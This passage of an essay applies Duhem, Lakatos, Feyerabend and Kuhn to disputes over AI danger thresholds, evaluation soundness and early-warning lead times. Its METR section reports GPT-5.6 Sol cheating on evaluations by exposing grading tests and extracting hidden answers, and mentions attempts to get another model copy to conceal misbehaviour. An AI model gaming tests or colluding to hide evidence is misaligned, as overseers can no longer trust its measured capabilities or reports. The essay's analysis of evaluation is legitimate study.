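| Model has the capability, test unsound | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.27, the overall chance of a pass, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the last column. The probability that the test is sound has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, because only the third row now contributes to it. The probability of T has fallen from 0.9 to 0.67, and the probability that the model has the capability, the danger the threshold was meant to catch, has risen from 0.10 to 0.33.

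The laboratory is therefore probably right that its test was unsound, and probably right that the model is harmless, but the probability that the model is dangerous has still more than tripled. The two sides in the dispute tend to argue as if these things could not all be true. A spokesman who says the test was faulty has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, but would still mislead people if he implied that the pass provided no information.

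T loses more credibility here than Newton's theory did, although the starting figures are the same. Dorling's explanation is that nearly all serious rivals to Newton's theory had just as much trouble explaining the moon's motion. He estimated that only about two per cent of them, weighted by plausibility, would have predicted an effect of the right kind without an outside disturbance. The only rival to T is that the model has the capability, which would make a pass expected. Dorling drew the same contrast with Marx. Most rivals to Marx's theory predicted that workers' living standards would rise, so when they rose, it was much harder to defend his theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, and the laboratory faces the same difficulty.

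Dorling also warned that the more probable claim does not always escape blame. When he gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.6 and the assumption about disturbances 0.9, the assumption still fell to 0.067, while the theory fell only to 0.56. How well the rival hypotheses account for the result matters more than which claim was more probable at the start.

### What the result depends on

The laboratory's figures are guesses, and other people would guess differently. The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

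| Change to the example | Danger before | Danger after a pass | Test sound before | Test sound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Model almost certainly lacks the capability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Model as likely as not to have it | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Test very probably sound | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Test probably unsound | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
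| Unsound test passes a weak model 1 time in 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Unsound test passes a weak model 9 times in 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

Someone who was nearly sure that the model was harmless still is, and now puts the probability of danger at 0.04. Someone who thought it an even bet now puts that probability at 0.82. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting points. They could use Bayes's rule to find where they differ, but it would not settle their disagreement.

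The danger goes up in every row. This must happen whenever a model with the capability is more likely to pass than a model without it, and a test without that property would be useless from the start. A laboratory that offers a test in January as evidence about a capability cannot consistently claim in October that a pass is no evidence, unless it has learned something new about the test.

The arithmetic also limits how confident the alarmed researchers can remain. Suppose they gave a probability of 0.9 to their prediction of an escape attempt and 0.6 to the assumption that the testers would notice one. If the testers are certain to see nothing whenever either claim is false, then seeing nothing lowers the probability of the prediction to 0.78 and that of the assumption to 0.13. The researchers may still believe in the danger, but with less confidence. They could remain as confident as before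 only if they had been certain all along that the testers would miss an attempt, and in that case they should not have named an attempt as a sign to watch for.

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), objected that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who say that Duhem's problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the blame that comes from learning that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. In the laboratory's case this gives T a probability of 0.78 and the test's soundness 0.13, the same as in the last row of the table. The rest of the rise in the probability that T is false, from 0.22 to 0.33, comes from the further assumption that a weak model passes an unsound test less often than a capable one does. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two solutions and prefers Dorling's. The comparison helps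 the laboratory separate the part of the alarm that follows from the contradiction alone from the part that depends on how an unsound test behaves, which it can investigate.

A higher score does not always justify more alarm. Dorling considered an experiment on extrasensory perception in which the subject names a thousand cards without a mistake. Believers say that the ability is delicate and depends on ideal conditions, so a perfect score would point to cheating and count against their claim. If the laboratory's model had completed all twenty tasks within a minute, the staff would have good reason to look for a leaked answer file before concluding that the model could do research.

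### Testing the test

Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argued that the Bayesian approach leaves Duhem's question unanswered. A Bayesian can reconstruct why an astronomer with certain beliefs blamed tidal friction, but the reconstruction does not establish which hypothesis should be blamed. In Mayo's view, scientists regularly solve such problems by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), in *Synthese*, makes a related case for Popper's approach. Auxiliary hypotheses can have their own records of passing or failing tests, which scientists can consult when a prediction fails.

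The laboratory can combine the two approaches. Suppose an auditor examines the October test without regard to what the result implies for the model. If the auditor finds that the test was sound, T is refuted, because a model that lacks the capability never passes a sound test. If the auditor confirms that the test was unsound, only the second and fourth rows of the first table remain, and the probability of danger is 0.036 divided by 0.216, or 0.17. That is half of 0.33 but still above the laboratory's initial 0.10.

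The remaining increase depends on the assumption that a weak model passes the unsound test only half the time, which can also be checked. The laboratory could give the faulty test, with the answer file still within reach, to an older model that everyone agrees cannot do a week's research. If the older model copies the answers and passes as often as a capable model would, the October pass is not evidence about T, and the danger returns to 0.10. If the older model fails, the laboratory still has to explain the October pass, even though it has found the fault in its test.

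An audit does less to bring people to agreement than one might hope. A critic who had initially put the probability of danger at 0.5 would put it at 0.82 after the pass and at 0.64 after learning that the test was unsound. The laboratory would go from 0.33 to 0.17, so the gap between them would barely change. They would reach the same conclusion only if the audit found the test sound, which gives the laboratory a motive to audit a pass half-heartedly.

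### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, met much the same problem in practice in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

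METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

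| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs support estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how cheated attempts are scored. Counting a cheated task as a failure relies on the auxiliary assumption that the model could not have done it honestly, which the cheating does not show. Counting it as a success assumes that breaking into the marking scheme is as good as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and so with an interval too wide to use.

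Suppose someone had set a horizon of forty hours, a full working week, as an alarm condition. Sol would not have met it under METR's usual rule, though the upper end of the interval is exactly forty. It would have met it under either of the other two treatments. METR fixed its rule before it saw Sol's results, so it cannot be accused of choosing the convenient one. That did not make the answer right, and METR said that it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

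METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is the Bayesian way of handling an unsound test, in which the tester relies on what was probable beforehand because the result is hard to interpret. The approach is reasonable, but a tester who relies on the trend will be slow to recognise a model that departs from it, which is a particular weakness when the purpose is to raise an alarm. The other scores also came from OpenAI, whose model was under test, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal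 oversight.

METR's remarks about Sol's behaviour resemble the alarmed researchers' reply. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR said, it could become more concerned, since they might have learned to escape detection. Taken alone, this reasoning would make bad behaviour reassuring and good behaviour worrying. But METR had evidence for its suspicion, since the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also said that checking whether a model had merely learned to hide would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

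Changing a test need not be suspect. In January METR (2026) reported new estimates for 14 models after it altered its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. The new estimates generally lay within the confidence intervals of the old ones. Anyone who changes a test can run the same check by trying the new version on models already measured with the old one. The check is harder when the dispute concerns tasks longer than earlier models could manage.

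METR revised its measurements again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results bear on the assumption, which the June dispute had not questioned, that success on tasks a computer can mark is a good guide to success at research.

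The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects that assumption. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's horizons measure performance on benchmarks, and that extrapolating from them greatly overstates the length of real research task an AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's own figures, in which the horizon for work inside the company, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, even an undisputed figure of 270 hours for Sol would not show that it could do weeks of research. Anyone who thinks Sol is less capable than the highest estimate suggests can therefore blame the cheating, the shortage of long tasks or the gap between benchmarks and real work, and there is some evidence for each.

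## Appraisal without a time limit: the objection of Feyerabend and Kuhn

Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of revisions but set no limit on how long a judge should wait. In the 1970 volume that contained Lakatos's essay, Feyerabend and Kuhn objected to the lack of a limit, and Feyerabend continued to press the objection for the rest of Lakatos's life. If they were right, Lakatos's standards are no help to someone who has to decide what to do on a particular day, as the imaginary laboratory must in October.

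### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Feyerabend's contribution to the volume, "Consolations for the Specialist", is largely an attack on Kuhn, and for much of it he recommends Lakatos's picture of science as the better one. He writes that a simple Popperian accepts or condemns a theory as soon as it comes up for discussion, whereas Lakatos gives the theory time to develop and judges it with hindsight. But Feyerabend objects that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so standards of this kind have practical force only if they come with a time limit. Against any such limit, he asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

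Written out, the argument is a dilemma:

- Either Lakatos's standards include a time limit or they do not.
- If they do, they condemn any programme that would have recovered after the limit, as Prout's did after a century. Lakatos had criticised Popper for condemning good programmes in much this way.
- If they do not, they never condemn any programme, because one that has failed so far may still recover.
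- Therefore the standards either repeat Popper's mistake or have no practical force.

Suppose a critic allows the laboratory three failed excuses, and it then offers a fourth. The three failures don't prove that the fourth excuse is wrong, and a limit of four would raise the same problem with the fifth.

Feyerabend thought that Lakatos had in effect abandoned permanent standards and kept them only as a "verbal ornament", a memorial to happier times when people believed they could run science by a few rational rules. Each episode has its reasons, he wrote, some already accepted and some invented along the way, but no single set of rules covers all the episodes. His slogan "anything goes" is easy to misread as a recommendation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that any stricter rule would exclude some of what his readers themselves regard as the best science.

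Feyerabend gave the argument a chapter, the sixteenth, in *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as a friend and fellow anarchist. Recent editions omit the chapter, and Ian Hacking's *Introduction to the Fourth Edition* notes that by 1988 only a footnote was left of its summary. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *feyerabend 16* (2018), Feyerabend restates Lakatos's terms accurately, down to the last stage of decay, when a programme offers only "solemn reassertions" of its original position and repeats its rivals' successes in its own vocabulary. He objected that, under Lakatos's standards, nobody had to do anything about a programme in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the result to a police force that may call people criminal or law-abiding but can never arrest anyone.

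The argument against time limits is weaker than it looks. Lakatos objected to the simple Popperian rule because it would condemn practically everything, since, as he said in his radio talk, all theories are born refuted and die refuted. A limit of thirty years would condemn far fewer good programmes than a limit of one failed experiment, yet Feyerabend treated the difference as minor. Lakatos also proposed to compare theories of scientific rationality by how much of the best science each represents as rational. By that measure, a rule that goes wrong in a few cases can still be a good rule. The exceptions would be anomalies, and Lakatos never thought anomalies were a sufficient reason to give anything up.

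He did not defend himself in this way. He would have had to choose a number, and his criteria give no way to work one out. Thirty years might suit chemistry but be absurd in a field where developers replace the models under test every few months. The number would have to come from something else, such as the harm that waiting could do.

### What Kuhn asked for

In his reply, Lakatos quoted Kuhn as demanding criteria that people can use "at the time" to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one, and as adding that without them Lakatos had told his readers nothing at all. The quotation is close to the original but omits its context. In "Reflections on My Critics", Kuhn's reply in the 1970 volume, Kuhn described two ways to read Lakatos, and the demand applies to only one of them.

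Kuhn had noticed that Lakatos required scientists to make many decisions, including which claims to protect from refutation, how improbable a result must be before it counts against a statistical theory, and whether a programme is progressive or degenerating. Lakatos may only have been listing these decisions and still owed his readers a procedure for making each one. In that case, Kuhn said, he had so far told them nothing. Or he may have meant the list as a complete set of orders. A scientist ordered to decide whether a programme is degenerating must face the question, then act on the answer by abandoning the programme or pursuing it.

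Kuhn believed that Lakatos's method worked as a set of orders, and he thought it still had value as that. A group whose members felt obliged to keep asking Lakatos's question would behave quite differently from a group that never asked it. So a laboratory that promised to put the question to its board after every revision would have gained something, even without an agreed way to answer it, because the board would have to record in the minutes whether the last explanation had held up. The board would be judging its own company, much as Kuhn's scientists judged their own work, but with more money at stake.

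Kuhn thought that scientists who all value accuracy, simplicity and breadth will still choose differently between theories, because their training and temperament differ. His critics saw this as a weakness. Kuhn replied that when even the most careful judgement may be wrong, it can be vitally important that people decide in different ways, because the group then spreads its risk. In a footnote he imagined an alternative in which someone calculates the probability of each rival theory and assigns a matching fraction of the profession to work on it, which he thought was ridiculous enough to prove his point.

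This partly answers Feyerabend. A science does not need a date for giving up a programme if its members give up at different times. Stas dismissed Prout's claim in 1860 and Marignac defended it, so chemistry as a whole kept both possibilities open without anyone having to set a time limit. However, this worked only because neither chemist's choice harmed the other.

### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos answered both critics in a note to *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, reprinted posthumously in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). He said that their objections were beside the point because they had confused appraisal, which is a judgement of how a programme stands, with advice about what to do about it. He had never offered a time limit because he was not telling anyone when to abandon a programme.

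Lakatos replied to Kuhn that he did specify criteria, meaning his definitions of progress and degeneration. This is a fair answer about how a programme stands today. But Kuhn also asked which programme to pursue, and in the same paper Lakatos admits that people can be wise about this only in hindsight. He compared the situation to a game. Spectators can read the score at any moment, but they cannot tell from the half-time score who will win, let alone whether the losing side should leave the field.

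Lakatos held that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but they must not "deny its poor public record". He wrote that the scores of both sides must be on public display at all times. In his view, playing a risky game is rational as long as one does not deceive oneself about the risk.

Lakatos used the same idea to answer Musgrave, his co-editor on the 1970 volume, who had asked when a historian should stop treating someone's loyalty to a programme as reasonable and start looking for a psychological or social cause. Lakatos offered no such point, but he distinguished honest loyalty from dishonest loyalty. Someone who has held out for forty years is being reasonable if they admit every failure, while someone who denies a failure after a week is not.

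A critic can therefore apply the test of honesty immediately, unlike most of what Lakatos proposed. The laboratory meets its duty if it says in October that its model passed twelve tasks against a threshold of ten, that the staff discounted four passes after seeing the score, and that it then raised the threshold. It breaks that duty if it says only that the model has not reached its danger threshold. If the January announcement and the score are public, a critic can tell which the laboratory has done without waiting for the rerun.

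But the duty is light. A laboratory could publish every failed explanation for ten years and keep scaling without breaking any of Lakatos's rules. Feyerabend had complained about this permissiveness.

Lakatos had been firmer in 1970, when he explained in a footnote to his essay that rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it. The arrival of a better rival was therefore a reason to stop. By the time of his reply, he thought a scientist could reasonably keep working on a programme even after a rival had overtaken it. The reply still contains rules for the "elimination" of programmes, though he says readers may substitute "shelved" if they prefer. He also thought that scientists could reasonably work on two rivals at once. For example, Newton had developed Descartes's whirlpool theory in detail to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws.

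### Editors and foundations

Lakatos seems to have felt that he had conceded too much, because he then limited the concession. He argued that those who stick to a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private. In his view, editors of scientific journals should refuse their papers, which will generally either solemnly reassert their position or absorb contrary evidence by adjusting the meaning of words, and research foundations should refuse them money.

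This seems to conflict with the claim that appraisal is not advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos held that philosophers should issue rules of appraisal, not tell scientists or grant-giving agencies what they ought to do. Yet the note sets out what foundations ought to do, on the basis of the appraisal. It also gives advice to editors and, indirectly, to scientists, since a programme that needs instruments and assistants cannot continue for long in private.

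One defence is that Lakatos gave different advice to different people. A single scientist may take the risk of working on a programme that is doing badly, but the editor and the foundation are allocating other people's attention and money, and may reasonably ask for a better record. This makes his position consistent but brings back the first half of Feyerabend's dilemma. If every foundation refuses money to every degenerating programme, a programme that would have recovered may end for lack of funds. Feyerabend could ask the foundations, as he asked Lakatos, why they did not wait a little longer.

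There is a better defence for journals. The faults that Lakatos expected editors to find are in the paper itself, so an editor can see them by reading it. A paper that only changes the meaning of a word predicts nothing, whatever its programme's record. An editor who judges papers this way can still accept one from a supporter of the same programme if it makes a new and testable prediction. Editors then need neither a time limit nor an opinion about whether the programme will recover. Lakatos did not put it quite like this, since he wrote as if papers by people who stick to a degenerating programme would nearly always have these faults.

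The defence does not work for foundations, because they pay for work that nobody has done yet. They have to forecast whether a programme will produce anything, which Lakatos had said nobody can do reliably. At best they can go by the record so far, which looks the same whether or not the programme is about to recover.

Lakatos knew that such decisions would be disputed, and in a footnote he compared them to a trial in which the jury uses common sense and the methodology is the judge who directs it. Popper's judge tells the jury to look for accepted observations that clash with accepted theories, while Lakatos's tells it to agree on which programmes are progressive and which are degenerating. Jurors may still disagree, for instance about whether an observation counts as a new fact. There must also be a right of appeal, in which people spell out and criticise the common sense behind a verdict,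 and sometimes criticise the law itself.

Lakatos came close to Kuhn's position when he admitted a jury. Kuhn had remarked that Lakatos relied throughout on the mature sensibility of trained scientists and not on logical rules. A court must reach a decision, and the law sets out what happens to the accused if the jury cannot agree, but Lakatos's methodology doesn't require a decision and has no rule for how to treat a programme until the jury reaches one.

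### Attempts at a repair

Feyerabend sometimes suggested that Lakatos had an answer, or would have had one, but did not live to write it up. Lakatos had planned a reply to *Against Method*, and the two men had meant to publish the exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their letters do not support Feyerabend's suggestion. Feyerabend sent Lakatos successive drafts of the argument over the last six years of Lakatos's life, and Lakatos's surviving letters contain cheerful threats to demolish Feyerabend but no counterargument. Musgrave tried to supply an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976. He evidently does not think he settled the matter, since the encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, which he co-wrote and which was revised in June 2026, still calls it an open problem.

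One possible repair combines Kuhn's remark about hedging with Lakatos's advice to foundations. The advice could tell a scientific community as a whole how to divide its effort among programmes. As a programme's record got worse, the community would give it less money and fewer posts, but not necessarily none. Nobody would have to set a date for abandoning the programme, so Feyerabend's question about waiting longer would not arise. The advice would still forbid a community to keep spending most of its money on a degenerating programme. It leaves open how fast the share should fall, but a mistake about the rate is easier to correct than the closure of a programme.

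This repair suits a science that has many laboratories and can divide its budget, but it helps much less when one organisation decides for everybody. If five companies can train a dangerous model and four of them stop, the world has not spread its risk. The fifth company's model may be as dangerous as if none had stopped, and the four cautious companies cannot confine the harm to those who took the risk.

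A reader could also accept Feyerabend's dilemma without drawing his conclusion. He welcomed the result because he thought that people should be free to hold on to any theory, and that rigid standards narrow people's lives. But the dilemma shows only that Lakatos's standards contain no rule for when to give up a theory. It doesn't count against a rule based on something else, such as a promise, a law or an estimate of the harm a mistake would do.

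### What the laboratory's director gets

The laboratory's director, say, must decide in October whether to go on scaling. She asks a follower of Lakatos how the laboratory's policy stands. He can tell her that the new version's standing depends on a rerun with the answers out of reach, and that a single revision is not yet a series. When she asks whether she should stop, he replies that he appraises programmes and does not give advice.

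She has still learned what she may not say in public and which result to look for in the rerun. Her board, the company's investors and the government can read the same record and act on it, and they are the nearest she has to Lakatos's editors and foundations. The comparison with a police force that makes no arrests overlooks their power to act. A hygiene inspector who can only post a score in a restaurant's window still affects how many people eat there. But the inspector does not work for the restaurant, and diners can read the score and go elsewhere. In October the laboratory is scoring itself, and the people a dangerous model would harm cannot opt out of exposure to it.

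Lakatos's permission to play a risky game also doesn't suit the director's situation well. A chemist who spent his life on Prout's claim after 1860 was risking his own career, so he only had to be honest with himself. The director is risking other people's safety, so being honest with herself is not enough to give her the right to take the risk.

If the director cannot conclude from an appraisal that she should stop scaling, she cannot conclude from it that she should continue either. In October the laboratory argued that the test was unsound and that scaling could therefore go on. The first claim is an appraisal and may well be correct, but the practical conclusion does not follow from it. A laboratory that defends itself by saying that nobody can yet show its policy to be degenerating is treating the lack of a verdict as permission. Its critics would make the same mistake if they treated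 the lack of a verdict as proof that it must stop.

Until there is a verdict, the laboratory will follow its default. A company that makes its money from larger models will normally keep building them. But in January it promised to stop if a model passed ten tasks, and someone could argue that the promise stands until a sound test shows that the model lacks the capability. The real dispute in October is over which default should apply, and Lakatos's methodology does not address it.

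The alarmed researchers are in a similar position. Lakatos would let them keep their belief that a capable model will try to escape, as long as they state publicly that they predicted an attempt and that the testers saw none. An official who judged their October reply the way one of Lakatos's editors would judge a paper might put it aside, because it explains the missing attempt and predicts nothing. That would be a fair judgement of the reply, but the official would have learned nothing about whether the model was dangerous.

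## Why an early warning cannot wait for hindsight

A government official who reads the laboratory's October policy and the alarmed researchers' October reply has less time than a historian of science. She wants to know whether either side is evading its own alarm condition, and she can use the answer only while a halt could still prevent something. What Lakatos and Duhem held about scientific theories seems to imply that she will not get it in time. The argument runs:

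1. Whether a revision belongs to a degenerating series shows only in what follows it.
2. Nobody can condemn a single revision taken alone.
3. An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough lead time, the time between the warning and the harm, for protective steps to work.
4. The later record will not be in before that time is over.
5. Therefore no verdict on a revision comes in time.

The argument needs all four premises. If critics could condemn a single revision without seeing the rest of the series, they would not have to wait, and if the harm were a century away, they would have time to wait. The first two premises rest on the history and logic of science, and apply to chemistry as much as to AI. The other two are estimates about a particular danger, so they may be true of one danger and false of another.

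### Conclusive verdicts and useful ones

The argument uses the word "verdict" in two senses. The first two premises rule out a conclusive verdict, one that no later discovery could overturn, but the conclusion rules out every verdict, including a well-founded guess. The conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that a verdict is worth nothing until it is conclusive. Hardly anyone would accept that premise, since doctors, for example, start treatment based on tests that are sometimes wrong.

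Suppose the official thinks the laboratory is as likely to be evasive as honest. She checks whether it published the original score and said what result a rerun should give. Suppose nine in ten honest laboratories would do both, and four in ten evasive ones. The probability that this laboratory is evasive then rises from 0.5 to 0.86 if it did not do both, and falls to 0.31 if it did. She has learned a good deal on the day of the revision, though she has proved nothing. These figures are guesses, and the check would be useless if evasive laboratories learned to pass it as often as honest ones.

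The premise about what follows a revision also holds better for a first revision than for a fifth, because by the fifth a critic can look up much of what followed the earlier four. Most series of revisions in AI are still short, so the official will often have only two or three versions to compare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

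### How early is early enough

The premise about lead time is close to a truism, but the time needed depends on the protective step. A company can stop a training run within hours. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. A warning that gives a company enough time can therefore come too late for a parliament. Preparation also shortens the time needed, for example when a government has already drafted an emergency law.

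A late alarm can still help when the harm is limited. After a dam breaks, for example, it can give people farther down the valley time to leave. But it is useless in a catastrophe that nobody survives.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee the harm that would justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsealed roads.

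Collingridge had learned from Popper to expect mistakes, so he recommended choices whose mistakes people could notice and correct easily, rather than better forecasts. In a 2010 article, Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt traced his dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questioned all three. The assumptions are certainly too simple for AI. People know something about the danger early and still have some power to act late, so the official faces a trade-off that worsens over time more than a choice between ignorance and powerlessness.

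Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. One of their examples is a kind of alarm condition in some current rules, which impose stricter duties when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Developers have since learned to improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. A regulator who changes the threshold will be making a revision after the fact, though probably an honest one.

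The scientists who keep this record have had trouble keeping it current. After the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing an early update because the field was changing too fast for a yearly survey. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which people who wanted to play down a danger called for "evidence-based" policy. Each request for one more study in such a campaign can be reasonable on its own, as we would expect from the Duhem-Quine thesis, but together the requests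 delay action.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite complaint, that many recent claims that AGI is near rest on narratives, improvised predictive models and mistaken arguments rather than the kind of evidence policy normally requires. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a story as a measurement. It is a weaker reason to wait, because for a danger without precedent, that kind of evidence may not exist until the harm occurs.

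Regulation can help produce evidence, which both versions of the dilemma can obscure by making evidence seem to arrive on its own. Casper and colleagues propose that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, likewise asks policymakers to generate evidence by setting up a system of reporting by leading developers. If the imaginary laboratory had to file its scores and its reasons with a regulator, the official could start judging its series months earlier.

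### Decades against months

Lakatos's cases took decades, and even Urbach's verdict on the IQ programmes stood for thirteen years. AI capabilities are changing much faster. METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon it measures had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) also put the doubling time at about four months.

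If the length of task that models can do doubled every four months for thirteen years, it would double thirty-nine times and grow from one hour to tens of millions of years, so the trend must break long before then. It is more useful to calculate the time left before the danger begins, which is D × log₂(H/h), where D is the doubling time, h is the length of task that models can do now and H is the length at which the danger begins. The official has that long to judge, minus the time that protective steps take.

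Suppose that models can now do forty-hour tasks, as in the laboratory's test, that the danger begins when they can do tasks of 2,000 hours, or a working year, and that the government needs twelve months to put its protections in place. Task length would have to grow fifty-fold, or double about 5.6 times, before the danger begins.

| Doubling time | Time until year-long tasks | Time left for judging |
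|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 16.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 months | 22.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 7 months | 39.5 months | 27.5 months |

At the four-month rate, the official has from October until about the following September to decide. That is just about enough time for the three failed excuses that would make the laboratory's series a degenerating one. At the 89-day rate, she would have to decide by the middle of February, when she would have only the first excuse to judge by. If the government needed two years for its protections, she would have no time to judge at either of the two faster rates. So the premise that the record comes too late is true on some plausible figures and false on others.

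The inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows whether danger begins at a horizon of a working year, and the measured horizon may be a poor guide to real research, as Naam argues. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about 4.6 doublings. At the four-month rate, that difference alone is eighteen months of lead time, more than the official has for judging in two of the three rows. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, which implies a slower doubling time of about seven months.

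Fast AI progress also brings in evidence faster. Copernicus's followers had to wait for better telescopes, and Prout's for a discovery in another field, but a prediction about the next AI model can be tested within months, when that model comes out. Whether a verdict arrives in time depends on how fast evidence comes in compared with how fast AI advances. The decades in Lakatos's cases show only how fast evidence came in, and only for sciences where each test took years.

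### When people heed the alarm

Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a warning never arrives. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. People have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much to prevent.

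The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), argued that the response to the Y2K bug was largely an overreaction and that many organisations could have repaired their systems as they failed. Sceptics like him point to Italy, South Korea and Russia, which did much less than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. They also point to the many small American firms and schools that made few repairs and opened as usual in January.

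Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the repairs, replied in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that the danger was real and that the work had averted it. Some unrepaired systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks, because countries that did little depended less on old custom-built software and used products that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

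The missing disaster is compatible with both accounts, but other evidence can help settle the dispute. The people who raised the alarm could predict that unrepaired systems would fail more often than repaired ones of the same kind, which is a new and testable claim in Lakatos's sense. The sceptics' comparisons tested this prediction, with mixed results. Engineers could also get evidence before the date by copying a system, setting its clock forward and watching what happened.

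If governments halted training in October and no catastrophe followed, hindsight would not show whether the alarmed researchers had been right. They would credit the halt, and the laboratory would say that no catastrophe had been coming. Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, and building the larger model to see whether it is dangerous would defeat the purpose of halting. People could compare a country that halted with one that did not, but only by running the risk in the second.

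### When nobody is left to record the miss

People remember who raised a false alarm. If the harm is limited, witnesses can also record that an alarm was missed, but nobody can do so after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Suppose that on each of a thousand planets an official dismisses a warning that AI is about to destroy everyone. On fifty planets the warning is right, and everyone dies. A historian who could visit only the 950 surviving planets would find that dismissing such warnings had never been a mistake, although it was a mistake one time in twenty. An adviser who always says "not yet" therefore has a perfect record on this kind of danger wherever anyone is alive to check it.

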